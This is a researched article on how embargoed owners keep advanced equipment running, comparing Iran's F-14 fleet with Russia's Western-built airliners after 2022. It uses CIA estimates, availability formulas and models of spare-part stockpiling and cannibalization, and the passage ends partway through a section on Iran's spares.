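# Keeping advanced equipment running under embargo, from Iran's F-14s to Russian airliners and chip plants

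## What a manufacturer supplies after the sale

A fighter jet, an airliner or a chipmaking machine can stay in use for decades, and for most of that time its owner keeps buying parts, repairs, technicians' time, manuals and software from the company that built it. Together, these are called vendor support. An embargo, a legal ban on supplying goods or services to a country, cuts off this support, but the owner still has the machines. It then has to keep them operational (able to do their basic job, such as flying or processing silicon wafers) with what it already has, can buy through unofficial channels or can make itself.

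Iran has kept advanced equipment running under embargo the longest. In the 1970s the shah's government bought the F-14 Tomcat, a US Navy fighter built by Grumman. It received 79 of them, along with a maintenance package, ten years of spare parts and American training for the pilots, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). The 1979 revolution ended the arrangement, but Iran kept part of the fleet flying. After the US Navy retired its Tomcats in 2006, Iran was the only operator left, according to Janes. Israeli airstrikes in March 2026 may have destroyed the last flyable ones.

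Russia's airlines were in a similar position in March 2022, when Boeing and Airbus stopped serving them days after the invasion of Ukraine. In *Wings Still Clipped?*, Daniel Salisbury (2025) puts imported aircraft at 80 per cent of the country's civil fleet, two-thirds of them from those two companies. Russian chip plants (fabs) lost their foreign suppliers at about the same time. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, based in Zelenograd outside Moscow, makes older kinds of chip and depends heavily on foreign-built tools.

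Taiwanese fabs make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Their machines include extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. If China seized such a plant in a war, it would have the tools without their manufacturers' support. The older cases are the nearest available evidence on how long the plant could keep running.

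### The parts of vendor support

Owners depend on the manufacturer in large part because it has the drawings, the tolerances, the test rigs and the list of which supplier makes which seal. They also tend to share the manufacturer's workshop, because one that can rebuild a radar or a jet engine pays for itself only if it serves many machines. In 2025, ASML made €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales, about a quarter, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned.

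An owner can lose this support without an embargo. In the early 2020s Iraq's air force was free to buy parts for its American F-16s, but spares were short and the contractors had left because of poor security. Corruption made both problems worse. *Clipped Wings?* (Salisbury, 2023) compares the resulting decay to that of an air force under embargo.

At the cheap end of vendor support are consumables, the items that wear out or get used up and then go in the bin: filters, seals, tyres, lamps, batteries. A missing one can stop a very expensive system. Iran's Phoenix missiles, the long-range weapon of the F-14, went out of use in 1986 for lack of thermal batteries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*. (Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, whom Michigan Public quotes, gives a different reason: Iran fired nearly all of them during the war with Iraq.)

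The manufacturer also supplies replaceable modules, such as a pump, a flight computer or a radar transmitter. A mechanic swaps the whole faulty unit for a spare and sends the faulty one away for repair, so the machine is out of action only briefly. With foreign equipment, the maker often does the repair. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a reuse rate of 90 per cent for parts returned from the field and the factory. An embargoed owner can no longer get modules repaired by the maker, so each failure permanently reduces the stock of working modules unless someone at home can mend the faulty one.

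Specialized workshops do the most extensive repairs, known as depot maintenance, while technicians do routine work where the machine operates. Some of the F-14's depot maintenance never moved to Iran; engineers in the United States serviced the most sensitive parts. Aircraft that are in a foreign workshop when an embargo begins may not come back.

All of this takes skilled labour, and the F-14 needed about 50 hours of maintenance for each hour in the air. Salisbury counts 800 Grumman engineers in Iran in the late 1970s. Iran also had its own technicians, some of whom had trained with Pratt & Whitney, which made the engines, and Hughes, which made the missiles. An Iranian pilot told Smithsonian magazine that many of these technicians left with the Americans.

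The manufacturer also supplies manuals, software and calibration, which are easier to overlook. A manual gives the steps and limits for each job, such as how tight a bolt should be or how deep a scratch is acceptable, and the manufacturer revises it with experience. Software runs both the machine and the diagnostic equipment that finds faults. Calibration is the adjustment of an instrument against a reference of known accuracy, and that reference may be foreign. Russia's own newest fighter, the Su-57, reportedly relies on a German-made product to calibrate its communications systems.

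Fault data is the hardest item for an owner to replace. A manufacturer receives defect reports from everywhere its machines are in use. When a bracket cracks at two or three airlines, the manufacturer can warn the others to inspect theirs. An airline cut off from these warnings learns of the defect when it appears on its own aircraft.

Anything the maker delivers as a continuing service stops on the first day of a ban, or as soon as the maker obeys it. This includes new parts, foreign workshops, visiting engineers, the telephone help line, manual revisions, software updates and defect warnings. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the F-14 lost parts and manufacturer support "overnight". *Boeing, Airbus Halt Support Services and Spare Parts Supply to Russian Airlines*, by Welsh, quotes Boeing's March 2022 announcement, which covered parts, maintenance and technical support together.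 By 2024, an Airbus representative was also including documentation among the things with no legal route to Russian carriers.

An owner's existing supplies and expertise last for different lengths of time. Spares last until failures use them up, though some engine parts must be replaced after a fixed number of flights, so the owner knows in advance when they will expire. An old manual stays correct until someone modifies the machine. Installed software keeps running unless it needs a licence key or fresh data, such as an airliner's navigation database, which goes out of date every 28 days. Instruments drift out of calibration over months or years. Skilled staff can work for a whole career if they stay, but many in Iran left. The American technicians left around the revolution, months before President Carter's sanctions, so Iran was short of technicians while it still had plenty of spares.

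Mechanical parts are easier to stockpile for an embargo than electronic ones. Parts such as bearings wear at a rate that engineers can predict from temperature, pressure and running time, according to the handbook in the U.S. Navy's *Operational Availability of Equipments and Weapons Systems* (2003), whereas electronic components fail at random. A country that expects an embargo can therefore estimate reasonably well how many bearings it will need, but it must keep extra circuit boards of every type or risk running short.

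### Availability

Engineers measure the combined result of all this as availability, the share of time in which a machine is operational:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

Downtime includes the repair itself and also the wait for a part, a technician or transport. The U.S. Navy handbook has a worked example, with invented numbers, that shows which of these matters more. A system fails once in every 1,000 hours of running, and a repair takes 3 hours. If the part were always on the shelf, the system would be up for 1,000 hours out of every 1,003, an availability of 99.7 per cent. Now add the wait:

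| Average wait per failure | Hours up | Hours down | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 99.7% |
| 1,200 hours (50 days) | 1,000 | 1,203 | 45% |
| 3,000 hours (about 4 months) | 1,000 | 3,003 | 25% |

The machine breaks down no more often in the last row than in the first, and the mechanics work just as fast. Making the machine more reliable would help only a little. With the four-month wait, a system that ran 30 per cent longer between failures would be available only 30 per cent of the time. To get back to 45 per cent through reliability alone, it would have to run about two and a half times as long between failures. That would require a redesign, which an owner without the drawings is very unlikely to manage.

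*Availability*, a short NASA guide by Tim Adams, separates inherent availability, which assumes ideal support, from operational availability, which includes real-world delays. In the first years of an embargo, nearly all the damage is to operational availability. The chip industry's trade association, SEMI, includes a related measure, "supplier-dependent uptime", in its equipment standard E10. Under the definition in Chemicool's *Supplier dependent uptime*, delays in the supplier's parts and service count against the machine, but maintenance delays that the user causes do not.

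The same ratio works for a fleet at a single moment. In another of the Navy's invented examples, 74 of 148 weapons are ready for use, partly because nobody makes some of the parts any more. The average wait isn't much help here, since a machine whose part will never arrive is down for good. But a fleet has an advantage over a single machine, because the dead machine's good parts can go into the others.

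Any such count depends on what qualifies as "up". SaRS's *Availability Demonstration* quotes a British defence standard that requires equipment to be usable "without any performance limitations". The looser test of being able to fly gives higher numbers. As war with Iraq approached in 1980, most of Iran's 77 surviving F-14s either could not fly or had radars that did not work. An F-14 that could fly but had no working radar would count as up under the looser test but not under the British standard.

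### Salisbury's model of what owners do

In *Clipped Wings?*, Salisbury, who studies arms embargoes at King's College London, sorts air forces' responses to them into six tactics. The examples below come from the paper's historical cases.

| Tactic | What the owner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Builds up spares before the embargo | Iran inherited large stocks from the shah's orders |
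| Cannibalise | Strips old or damaged aircraft for parts | By May 1980 Iran was stripping many of its F-14s |
| Procure | Finds new sources abroad for parts, technicians or whole aircraft | Rhodesia reportedly sent its harder maintenance work to South African companies |
| Maintain | Makes spare parts at home | South Africa reportedly made all the spares for its French-built helicopters by 1979 |
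| Replicate | Copies or reworks a foreign design | South Africa rebuilt its French Mirage III fighters as the Cheetah, with Israeli help |
| Innovate | Designs new aircraft | The Soviet Union and China built their own jets under Western export controls |

The first three are strategies of dependency, since the owner still relies on past or present foreign production, while the last three aim at self-sufficiency. Technical difficulty rises down the list. Cannibalising requires mechanics who can take a part out of one machine and fit it to another. Procurement also requires the ability to judge what is being bought. Sellers on the grey market, where genuine parts change hands without the manufacturer's authorization, vary in reliability, and the black market is worse. Making a part at home requires the right alloy, sufficiently precise machine tools and some way of testing the result. Building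 a new aircraft requires all of that for many thousands of parts, plus the design.

No state in Salisbury's survey moves through these stages one at a time. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was making helicopter parts, taking French spares under old contracts, upgrading fighters with Israeli technology and buying through smugglers, all at once. One smuggling network sent the South African air force 79 shipments over seven years, mostly parts for C-130 transport planes, worth $2.4 million. About a tenth of the 6,100 staff at the country's main aerospace company were reportedly foreigners. Dependency and self-sufficiency also overlap. By the late 1980s South Africa claimed it could build jet engines, but it had to import the titanium. On Salisbury's reading of the record, no embargo has ever blocked all supplies.

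*Will the Arms Embargoes Clip the Wings of Russian Air Power?* (Salisbury 2023), a short companion article, lists three things that determine how well the tactics work: the technological capacity the state already had, whether it saw the embargo coming, and what kind of equipment it operates. The kind of equipment probably matters most when comparing different industries. Rhodesia's Vampires and Hunters were simple early jets, so what its engineers achieved with them is little guide to maintaining an F-14, let alone a lithography tool.

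In September 2025 Salisbury applied the model to Russia and found evidence of both strategies at once, with "limited success". Russia was buying through intermediaries on a large scale and continuing import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones. Salisbury found evidence of cannibalization among the airlines but no clear public sign of it in the air force, where secrecy would hide it.

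Salisbury calls the framework "illustrative in nature, rather than practical or predictive", and it is best read as a catalogue of what owners try. It also emphasises hardware. It includes foreign technicians as something to procure, but has no separate categories for manuals, software, calibration or fault data. That omission matters little for a 1960s jet, but an airliner or a chipmaking tool relies on all four, and spare parts do not replace them.

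## How many aircraft kept flying in Iran and Russia

Iran's F-14s and Russia's Western-built airliners both flew for years after experts had expected them to stop, but both fleets shrank. How much they shrank is harder to establish, because the people counting them disagreed about what makes an aircraft operational. Iran was also at war for most of the 1980s, so it lost aircraft to Iraqi fire as well as to missing parts.

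### Iran's fighters in the war with Iraq

In *Iran*, a memorandum from May 1980, CIA analysts wrote that they could not tell how many of Iran's 76 F-14s were operational, but they expected few, if any, to be airworthy after December. Iraq invaded in September. About a dozen F-14s were back in service within days of the first border clashes, according to Smithsonian magazine.

Four years later the agency tried again. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), an assessment from September of that year, has these estimates for Iran's three types of American fighter:

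| Type | Owned, Sept 1980 | Operational, Sept 1980 | Lost in the war | Owned, July 1984 | Operational, July 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-14 | 76 | 30 | 6 | 70 | 15 |
| F-4 | 195 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 35 |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 446 | 233 | 196 | 230 | 70 |

The CIA thought its loss and readiness figures for the F-4 and F-5 were probably accurate to within ten aircraft, though the rows for those two types don't quite add up. The 1980 operational figures are less certain than they look, because the agency seems to have multiplied each type's inventory by an estimated readiness rate of 40 per cent for the F-14, 50 for the F-4 and 60 for the F-5.

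These numbers allow a rough split between the effects of combat and poor maintenance. If Iran had kept the same share of its surviving aircraft operational in 1984 as in 1980, it would have had 40 working F-4s. It actually had 35, so the F-4 force shrank almost entirely because the war destroyed aircraft. Iran would also have had 28 working F-14s, but it had 15. Most of that decline came from aircraft that Iran still owned but could not fly. The F-5 falls between the two, since Iran would have had 48 working and actually had 20.

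Iran lost about as many F-4s as it had in flying condition at the start of the war, yet it could still fly 35 in 1984. Its mechanics must have returned about thirty grounded F-4s to service.

The embargo was only one of the Iranian air force's problems. The CIA said restrictions on American parts played a "key role" in poor maintenance, but the new government had also purged more than a third of the shah's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war, and at least another third died in its first two years. Some ground crew who resented the pilots' privileges sabotaged aircraft, causing an F-5 to crash in 1982 and forcing several F-14s to make emergency landings. The F-14 force was also very new at the time of the revolution. Fewer than 100 pilots had trained on the aircraft, and only three of them had finished the full combat course, according to the CIA's 1980 memorandum.

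Many of the aircraft that could still fly were poorly armed. At Bandar Abbas, a base on the Gulf, only six of 13 aircraft carried a full load of air-to-air missiles in 1984. The electronic warfare equipment on the F-4s was in such disrepair that headquarters ordered crews to remove it. The CIA concluded that Iran could still raid tankers and lightly defended targets but could not sustain an air campaign against Iraq.

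### Why the F-14 counts differ

The CIA's other count from 1984, *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft*, was published that March and based on satellite and aerial photographs. It estimated that 14 to 20 F-14s, 30 to 36 F-4s and 17 to 21 F-5s were operational at the end of 1983, with "operational" meaning only "capable of flight".

To tell working aircraft from derelicts, the analysts looked at where each one was parked and whether there was activity around it. Aircraft parked at random in groups away from the runway were junk that mechanics had stripped for parts. Others near runways did not work either, and the analysts suspected that Iran had put them there to look operational. Some airframes were visibly missing pieces; a tanker at Shiraz had lost its left wingtip and had not flown for over a year. Aircraft inside shelters were the hardest to judge. The analysts assumed that these did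 not work, because they saw none of the activity that normally surrounds a working aircraft.

The number of operational aircraft rose slightly in the second half of 1983, when combat and wear should have reduced it. The analysts could not explain the rise. They guessed that Iran had become better at moving parts from grounded aircraft to working ones, or was flying more aircraft with some systems broken. Informants had already reported that Iran flew aircraft with broken systems.

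Other sources give higher numbers. Smithsonian magazine reports that Iran tried to keep about 60 F-14s operational at first, then 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told NPR that Iran kept 20 to 30 operational during the war.

Different definitions could account for much of the gap. In its September report, the CIA counted 65 to 80 "fully operational" fighters of all types. It allowed that the total might be as high as 120, but thought that many of the extra aircraft lacked the equipment or weapons to fight. A looser definition could therefore raise the count by half or more. Smithsonian magazine also mentions that about 40 per cent of the F-14 fleet was combat-ready at any one time, but it is unclear whether "fleet" means the 70 or so surviving aircraft or the 40 that Iran was trying to keep in use. The first reading gives about 28 combat-ready F-14s, which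 is within Nadimi's range, and the second gives 16, which is close to the CIA's figure.

The photographs probably led to some undercounting too. Iran used its F-14s sparingly, mainly to deter Iraqi raids on places such as the Khark Island oil terminal, and an aircraft that left its shelter once every two weeks could easily seem unable to fly in satellite photographs. In January 1984 an American satellite photographed eleven F-14s in the open at Isfahan, one of their two main bases, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. More were presumably under cover.

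The higher figures also have weaknesses. Smithsonian magazine relied heavily on Iranian veterans, several of them under pseudonyms, who had spent years hearing that their aircraft had been a failure. The air force's records are unreliable because officials altered them during and after the war. But Iran's enemies could badly underestimate how many F-14s were flying. An Iraqi pilot whom F-14s shot down in February 1986 told his interrogator that Iran had no operational F-14s.

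Iran could probably fly between 15 and 30 F-14s in the mid-1980s, of which probably about 15 or fewer had a working radar and usable missiles. Even 15 flyable aircraft is far better than CIA analysts had expected in 1980.

### The last F-14s

After the war the fleet declined slowly. Through the 1990s and 2000s, outside estimates put the number of flyable F-14s at around two dozen, sometimes more, but few could carry out every mission the aircraft was built for. By then Iran faced ageing airframes, corrosion from the humid Gulf air and a shortage of money, as well as the embargo.

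Tom Cooper, an Austrian military analyst who has written several books on the Iranian F-14s, believes that about ten were operational when war with Israel and the United States began in February 2026. Israel had already destroyed some in its shorter war with Iran in June 2025, when its military released footage of strikes on two F-14s on 16 June and on three more on 21 June. The Space Review reports that commercial satellite images showed at least eight wrecked F-14s at Isfahan on 9 March 2026.

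Losing eight of ten working aircraft would nearly finish the fleet, and The Space Review treats it as finished. Cooper is less sure. He told NPR, in a story Michigan Public carried, that some of the targets in Israel's footage were wooden decoys that had stood in the same spots for years. It is also unclear how many of the real aircraft could still fly. Either way, the fleet's last large losses came from bombs, after 47 years without vendor support.

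### What forecasters expected of Russian airlines

Forecasts for Russia in early 2022 were even gloomier. In his *February 2022 Letter*, the American aviation consultant Richard Aboulafia (2022) expected stocks of parts and cannibalization to keep the airliners flying "for a few weeks or months", after which the fleet would "simply grind to a halt". Isidore, writing for CNN Business, also thought that necessary parts could run out within weeks. The investment bank Jefferies expected six months to a year of fairly normal flying and saw a risk that most of the fleet would be grounded within a few years, according to Air Freight News' *Russian air travel could disappear as planes aren’t serviced*.

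Russian airlines were still flying in November 2022. In DW's *Sanctions* (2022), Aboulafia said this was because sanctions were leaky and the airlines had stocks of parts and were taking more from idle aircraft. Many aircraft were idle because other countries had closed their airspace to the airlines, which could therefore concentrate on domestic routes. Aboulafia still expected a sharp drop in flying, and called the arrangement "a six-to-12-month story".

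The Russian government's own forecasters were pessimistic too. In April 2022 an unnamed person at the Transport Ministry spoke of grounding between half and two-thirds of the fleet by 2025 for use as spare parts, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The ministry's draft plan, which AIN's *Russian Transport Ministry Sees Sharp Drop in Air Traffic by 2025* (2022) describes, had two scenarios. In the base case airlines would strip about a third of their Boeings and Airbuses. In the pessimistic case they would strip half of their imported jets, because they could neither buy parts abroad nor copy them at home. The outcome for 2025 was better than either:

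| | Base case for 2025 | Pessimistic case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 76.3 million | 58.2 million | almost 109 million |
| Aircraft of all makes | 999 | 870 | 1,135 |

The passenger figure comes from the head of Rosaviatsia, the civil aviation regulator, as reported in Gureeva's *Российские авиакомпании с начала года перевезли более 80 миллионов пассажиров* (2026). The fleet figure is also Rosaviatsia's, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The ministry's forecast was closer for aircraft than for passengers. Its fleet forecast was 12 per cent too low even in the base case, but actual traffic was over 40 per cent higher than the forecast. Part of the difference is that airlines used their remaining aircraft more intensively. Odessa Journal's *Russian airlines will fly less due to a shortage of aircraft* reports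 that Rosaviatsia credited this for growth in traffic.

A few predictions were more accurate. In *Though Cut Off From Western Support Russian Seized Airliners Could Still* (March 2022), Tegler thought the aircraft could keep flying for years. Ali Dadpay, a University of Dallas professor who has written about the sanctions on Iran, expected worse service but no halt, in comments on the website of the British consultancy Cebr (2022). He was right about the outcome but wrong about the reason. He thought airlines could turn to Russian-made aircraft, but foreign aircraft carried 95 per cent of passengers in 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023), and a later figure from Odessa Journal is 90 per cent.

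Predictions of collapse continued. In October 2025 Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service warned that the Russian civil fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026 (Espreso, *Russia’s civil aircraft fleet could halve by 2026*, 2025). Ukraine had an obvious interest in the sanctions appearing to work. By the summer of 2026 the fleet had not shrunk by anything close to that much.

### Russian aircraft on the ground in 2026

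The best recent count is from the Russian business daily Kommersant. Its journalists used flight-tracking data to find out which aircraft at the 11 largest airlines were not flying on 28 June 2026, in the middle of the busy season. These airlines carry more than 90 per cent of Russia's passengers. Kommersant's *Великий почин* (2026) puts the share on the ground at 19.3 per cent, and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Авіакомпанії РФ тримають на землі 19,3% парку*, a Ukrainian account of the same article, has the breakdown:

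| Airlines | Fleet | On the ground | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group (three airlines) | 349 | 37 | 11% |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| The other seven | 218 | 60 | 28% |
| All 11 | 673 | 130 | 19% |

(The published fleet sizes add up to 671, two short of the published total.)

Industry sources told Kommersant that it is normal for up to 10 per cent of aircraft to be on the ground in summer, when some are always in for planned maintenance. On that basis, Russia had about 63 more aircraft on the ground than normal. The state-controlled Aeroflot group was close to the normal level. S7, the largest private airline, accounted for more than a third of the excess, and 32 of its 33 idle aircraft were A320neo-family Airbuses with engine trouble. Airlines elsewhere have also grounded A320neos over engine faults, but they can send the engines to the manufacturer.

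Kommersant attributed the idle aircraft mainly to slow maintenance. Its sources did not expect a drastic fall in traffic and thought the figure was not bad for a fifth year under sanctions. Experts in BFM.ru's *У российских перевозчиков простаивает 20% от парка самолетов* (2026) agreed.

Rosaviatsia officially classed 1,088 of 1,135 aircraft, or 96 per cent, as airworthy in late 2025, but only 81 per cent of the big airlines' aircraft were flying the following June. The two counts cover different fleets, but the gap probably exists mainly because, as with the F-14s, an aircraft can have valid papers while it waits in a hangar for an engine.

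Russian airlines permanently withdrew 58 aircraft in 2024 because of repair problems, according to Odessa Journal. In October 2025 the head of Rosaviatsia warned that Russia could lose another 339 within five years in the worst case, or about 68 a year. Of those, 109 would be foreign-made and 230 would be Russian or Soviet designs. Many of the 230 are old, though the Superjet, Russia's main modern airliner, also depends on Western components.

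Traffic started to fall in 2026. Russian airlines carried 87.9 million passengers from January to October, 5.6 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Prime's *Пассажиропоток российских авиакомпаний в январе-октябре снизился на 5,6%* (2026). Domestic traffic fell by 7.5 per cent, while international traffic was flat. In October, total traffic fell by 10.5 per cent. The economy ministry had forecast 108.5 million passengers for the year, according to AEX.RU's *Пассажиропоток российских авиакомпаний в октябре снизился на 10,5%* (2026). If November and December match the same months of 2025, the total will be about 104 million.

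A shortage of aircraft is only one possible cause of this decline. Aeroflot attributed its own October decline to temporary airport restrictions and to a decision to move aircraft from short routes, such as Moscow to St Petersburg, to longer ones. Kommersant's *«Аэрофлот» сократил перевозки в октябре* (2026) reports that the company's passenger numbers fell by 1 per cent in the first ten months of the year, while the distance those passengers flew rose by 5 per cent. Jet fuel was also scarce. Ukrainian strikes on refineries had led Russia to ban jet fuel exports, and in June the airline Azimuth complained of an acute shortage in the south.

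The Russian government is nevertheless acting as if it needs more aircraft. In October 2026 Russia asked Vietnam to lease it airliners with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The aircraft would have to be Boeings or Airbuses, so Vietnamese airlines would risk American or European sanctions. Russian airlines also planned to bring old Tupolevs, Ilyushins and Antonovs out of storage during 2026.

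A month after the approach to Vietnam, the Transport Ministry proposed letting airlines fly unreturned foreign-leased aircraft until the end of 2028. The rule dates from March 2022, and the government has already extended it once, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) puts the number of leased aircraft at 515 when the sanctions began. Some went back, Russian buyers acquired some and foreign authorities seized others, which left 407. Airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of these by 2025. The extension would give airlines legal permission to fly the aircraft but would not help maintain them. The proposal suggests that the ministry expects no replacements before 2029.

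### Malfunctions and deaths

Keeping aircraft in service without the manufacturer's support could also make them less safe, but the evidence depends heavily on what kind of event one counts.

Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, found more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to a cancelled flight or an emergency landing between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same months of 2024. It took the cases from Aviaincident, a channel that collects reports of such events, so better reporting could explain part of the rise.

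JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety, counts far fewer incidents. Its database has recorded an average of 66 a year in Russia since 2022, minor and serious together, a clear increase on earlier years. It had just over 60 for 2025 by October, so it shows no fourfold jump that year. *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (Benson, 2025) quotes JACDEC's chief executive, Jan-Arwed Richter, who thinks a lack of certified parts may be behind some of the increase, "but not to an extent where aircraft actually crash". Richter adds that some of it reflects more open reporting. However, the count may be too low, since the head of another flight safety company claims that Russian airline staff leave some incidents unreported.

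Deaths have not clearly risen. They have averaged about 30 a year over the past decade, against 71 a year between 2000 and 2010, when Russian airlines had full access to Western parts. In 2025, 53 people had died by October, but 48 of them died when a Soviet Antonov An-24 from 1976 crashed in July. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant in Lithuania, argues that sanctions still contributed, because without them an airline would probably have retired such an old aircraft. That is plausible, though he also explains that many remote airports cannot handle newer jets.

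Iran's civil airlines, which have been under sanctions for much longer, had also gone three years without a fatal accident when Novaya Gazeta Europe examined their record in 2023. Both countries' records fit with airlines dealing with most faults by cancelling the flight or parking the aircraft, in which case losing vendor support would reduce the number of aircraft available long before it caused deaths. The records don't prove that flying without vendor support is safe, because fatal crashes are so rare that the crash of one full airliner would raise the Russian average for years.

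### How much the embargo explains

Aircraft in both countries lasted through the early years partly because they flew less. The CIA estimated that in the spring of 1980 Iran was flying its F-4s and F-5s at only 10 to 20 per cent of the rate before the revolution, partly to save spares. Russian airlines were forced to fly less. In 2019 they carried a record 128 million people, 43 per cent of them on international flights, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 55 million international passengers, compared with 23 million in the first ten months of 2025.

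Domestic traffic, however, recovered completely. Russian airlines carried about 73 million domestic passengers in 2019 and had already carried 70 million in the first ten months of 2025. The lost passengers are therefore international ones, and closed airspace explains most of that loss better than missing parts do. The same is true of the widebody jets that fly long routes. The number in service fell by 48 per cent in 2022, which Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation* attributes to the loss of international business.

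Comparing aircraft within one country gives a better idea of the embargo's own effect. Iran's military transports faced the same purges and American restrictions as its fighters. At the end of 1983 the CIA counted twelve operational Boeing 747s and none grounded, and eight operational 707s with one grounded. Of Iran's 60 prewar C-130s, a purely military type, only 28 to 37 were operational. The fighters, which also flew in combat, fared worst. Iran could still buy parts for its Boeings on the civilian market, but had almost no such option for the F-14.

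The F-14, Iran's newest and most complex fighter, had the lowest share in working order in both 1980 and 1984. In 1984, 21 per cent of the surviving F-14s were operational, against 44 per cent of the F-4s. The simpler F-5 had dropped to 25 per cent by then, so complexity alone does not explain the differences. Russian airlines show a similar pattern. According to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026), the airlines in most difficulty have more of the newer Western aircraft. Even at Aeroflot, which has kept nearly nine-tenths of its group's fleet flying, three of the six A320neos had not flown for over a year.

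## Stockpiles and cannibalization

An owner that loses its supplier can still get parts at home from its stock of spares and by cannibalizing broken machines, known as donors. It can use both sources without going through customs or middlemen, but neither can grow.

### Why swapping parts helps

Suppose an owner has N machines, and each needs one working unit of several types of part. If nobody moves parts around, a machine runs only when all of its own parts happen to work. If faults strike at random, the number running is about

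N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ is the fraction of the first part type that works, p₂ the fraction of the second, and so on. If mechanics can move parts freely, they can put the good ones together in the same machines. The number running is then at most

N × (the smallest of p₁, p₂, … pₖ)

because every machine needs one unit of the scarcest part. Here is an illustrative example with 70 aircraft, about the number of F-14s Iran owned in 1984, and five part types:

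| Share of units that work | Aircraft running without swapping | Aircraft running with swapping, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all five types | 23 | 56 |
| 80% of four types, 30% of the fifth | 9 | 21 |

Swapping parts more than doubles the number of working aircraft in both rows. But in the second row, the owner has 56 good units of each of the four common parts and can use only 21 of each. To get back to 56 working aircraft, it needs 35 more units of the fifth part, and more units of the other four would not help.

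Swapping parts helps more with complicated machines. With 20 part types instead of five, all at 80 per cent, an owner who never swapped parts would probably have one working aircraft at most, while an owner who swapped perfectly could still have 56.

Actual fleets do worse than the upper limit. Faults also tend to cluster, because a crash landing ruins many parts of one aircraft at once, and swapping parts then gains less. Swapping takes time too, since someone must remove the good part from the donor and later fit another if the donor is to fly again.

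### How long the parts last

Swapping makes better use of the working parts but does not add to them. Take a part that nobody in the country can repair. The owner has U working units in total, counting those on shelves, in donors and in the machines that are running. It keeps n machines in use for h hours a year each, and a unit lasts L hours on average. The fleet therefore uses up nh/L units a year. Since n units have to stay in the running machines, the surplus is U − n, and it lasts

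(U − n)L / (nh) years

before the fleet must shrink.

As another example, let U be 70 and L be 500 hours, with 20 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year. Together they fly 4,000 hours and wear out eight units a year, so the surplus of 50 lasts about 6 years. If the owner halves the flying hours, it lasts about 12.5 years, which is why embargoed owners ration use. If the owner instead parks ten aircraft and flies the other ten twice as much, the surplus lasts only 7.5 years, because the total flying stays the same.

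Home repair works as well as rationing. If a workshop can mend half of the units that fail, the surplus again lasts 12.5 years.

Once the surplus is gone, every failure grounds an aircraft. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, the fleet in this example would halve about every 21 months. The number of flying aircraft can therefore hold steady for years and then drop quickly, so a steady number is poor evidence that the owner has plenty of parts left.

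The formula treats a part from a donor as new. That is reasonable for most electronics, but a used bearing or turbine blade already has some wear, so the formula overestimates its remaining life. Rubber seals and batteries also age in storage, so flying less does not preserve them.

### Iran's spares

Iran's F-14s came with ten years of spare parts, which should have lasted into the late 1980s. But by May 1980, four months before Iraq invaded, Iran was already stripping many of the aircraft for parts, even though its air force was flying very little.

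There are two likely reasons. A ten-year stock is an average over thousands of part types, but how long the fleet can keep flying depends on whichever essential type runs out first. The planners had also expected American workshops to keep repairing the most sensitive parts, so the stock was probably too small to replace every one that failed.

The war then added a lot of flying. According to the CIA, by 1984 F-14s were flying patrols of four to six hours, with two or three aerial refuellings. Keeping one aircraft on patrol around the clock for a year takes 8,760 flying hours. In the example above, that much flying would use up the surplus in under three years instead of six. Iran's actual rate of use is unclear, though by 1984 it had largely restricted its fighters to defending its own territory, which saved parts as well as aircraft.

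Intelligence from that year shows cannibalization on a large scale. In its March report, the CIA counted 40 to 46 non-operational fighters in the open at airfields and repair facilities. Most were F-5s, and most were obvious derelicts. Much of the repair and stripping of F-4s took place at the state company Iran Aircraft Industries, where the number of F-4s had been growing since early 1982. Overhauling an F-4 took four to six months, compared with two or three before the war, so about twice as many would be in the workshop at any time if they arrived at the same rate.

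In this report, analysts guessed that better cannibalization had raised the number of working aircraft in late 1983. The September report was much bleaker. More than 150 fighters, two-thirds of those Iran had left, were out of action. Mechanics had already cannibalized most of them, and Iran had "nearly exhausted" the parts left on them. Avionics (the aircraft's electronics), engine components, flight controls and radars were in the shortest supply, but the CIA also found shortages of simple items such as tyres.

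The two reports are compatible, because a more efficient stripping programme keeps more aircraft flying at first but uses up the donor aircraft sooner. The explanation in March was only a guess, though, and a photograph would have looked the same if Iran had been flying more aircraft with broken systems. There is good evidence that Iran stripped most of its idle fighters, but only weak evidence of how many extra aircraft this kept flying.

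Combat affected the supply of donors too, because an aircraft that an enemy shoots down takes its parts with it. Using the CIA's figures for July 1984, the three types compare like this:

| Type | Lost in the war | Operational | Owned but not operational | Possible donors per working aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-14 | 6 | 15 | 55 | 3.7 |
| F-5 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| F-4 | 100 | 35 | 45 | 1.3 |

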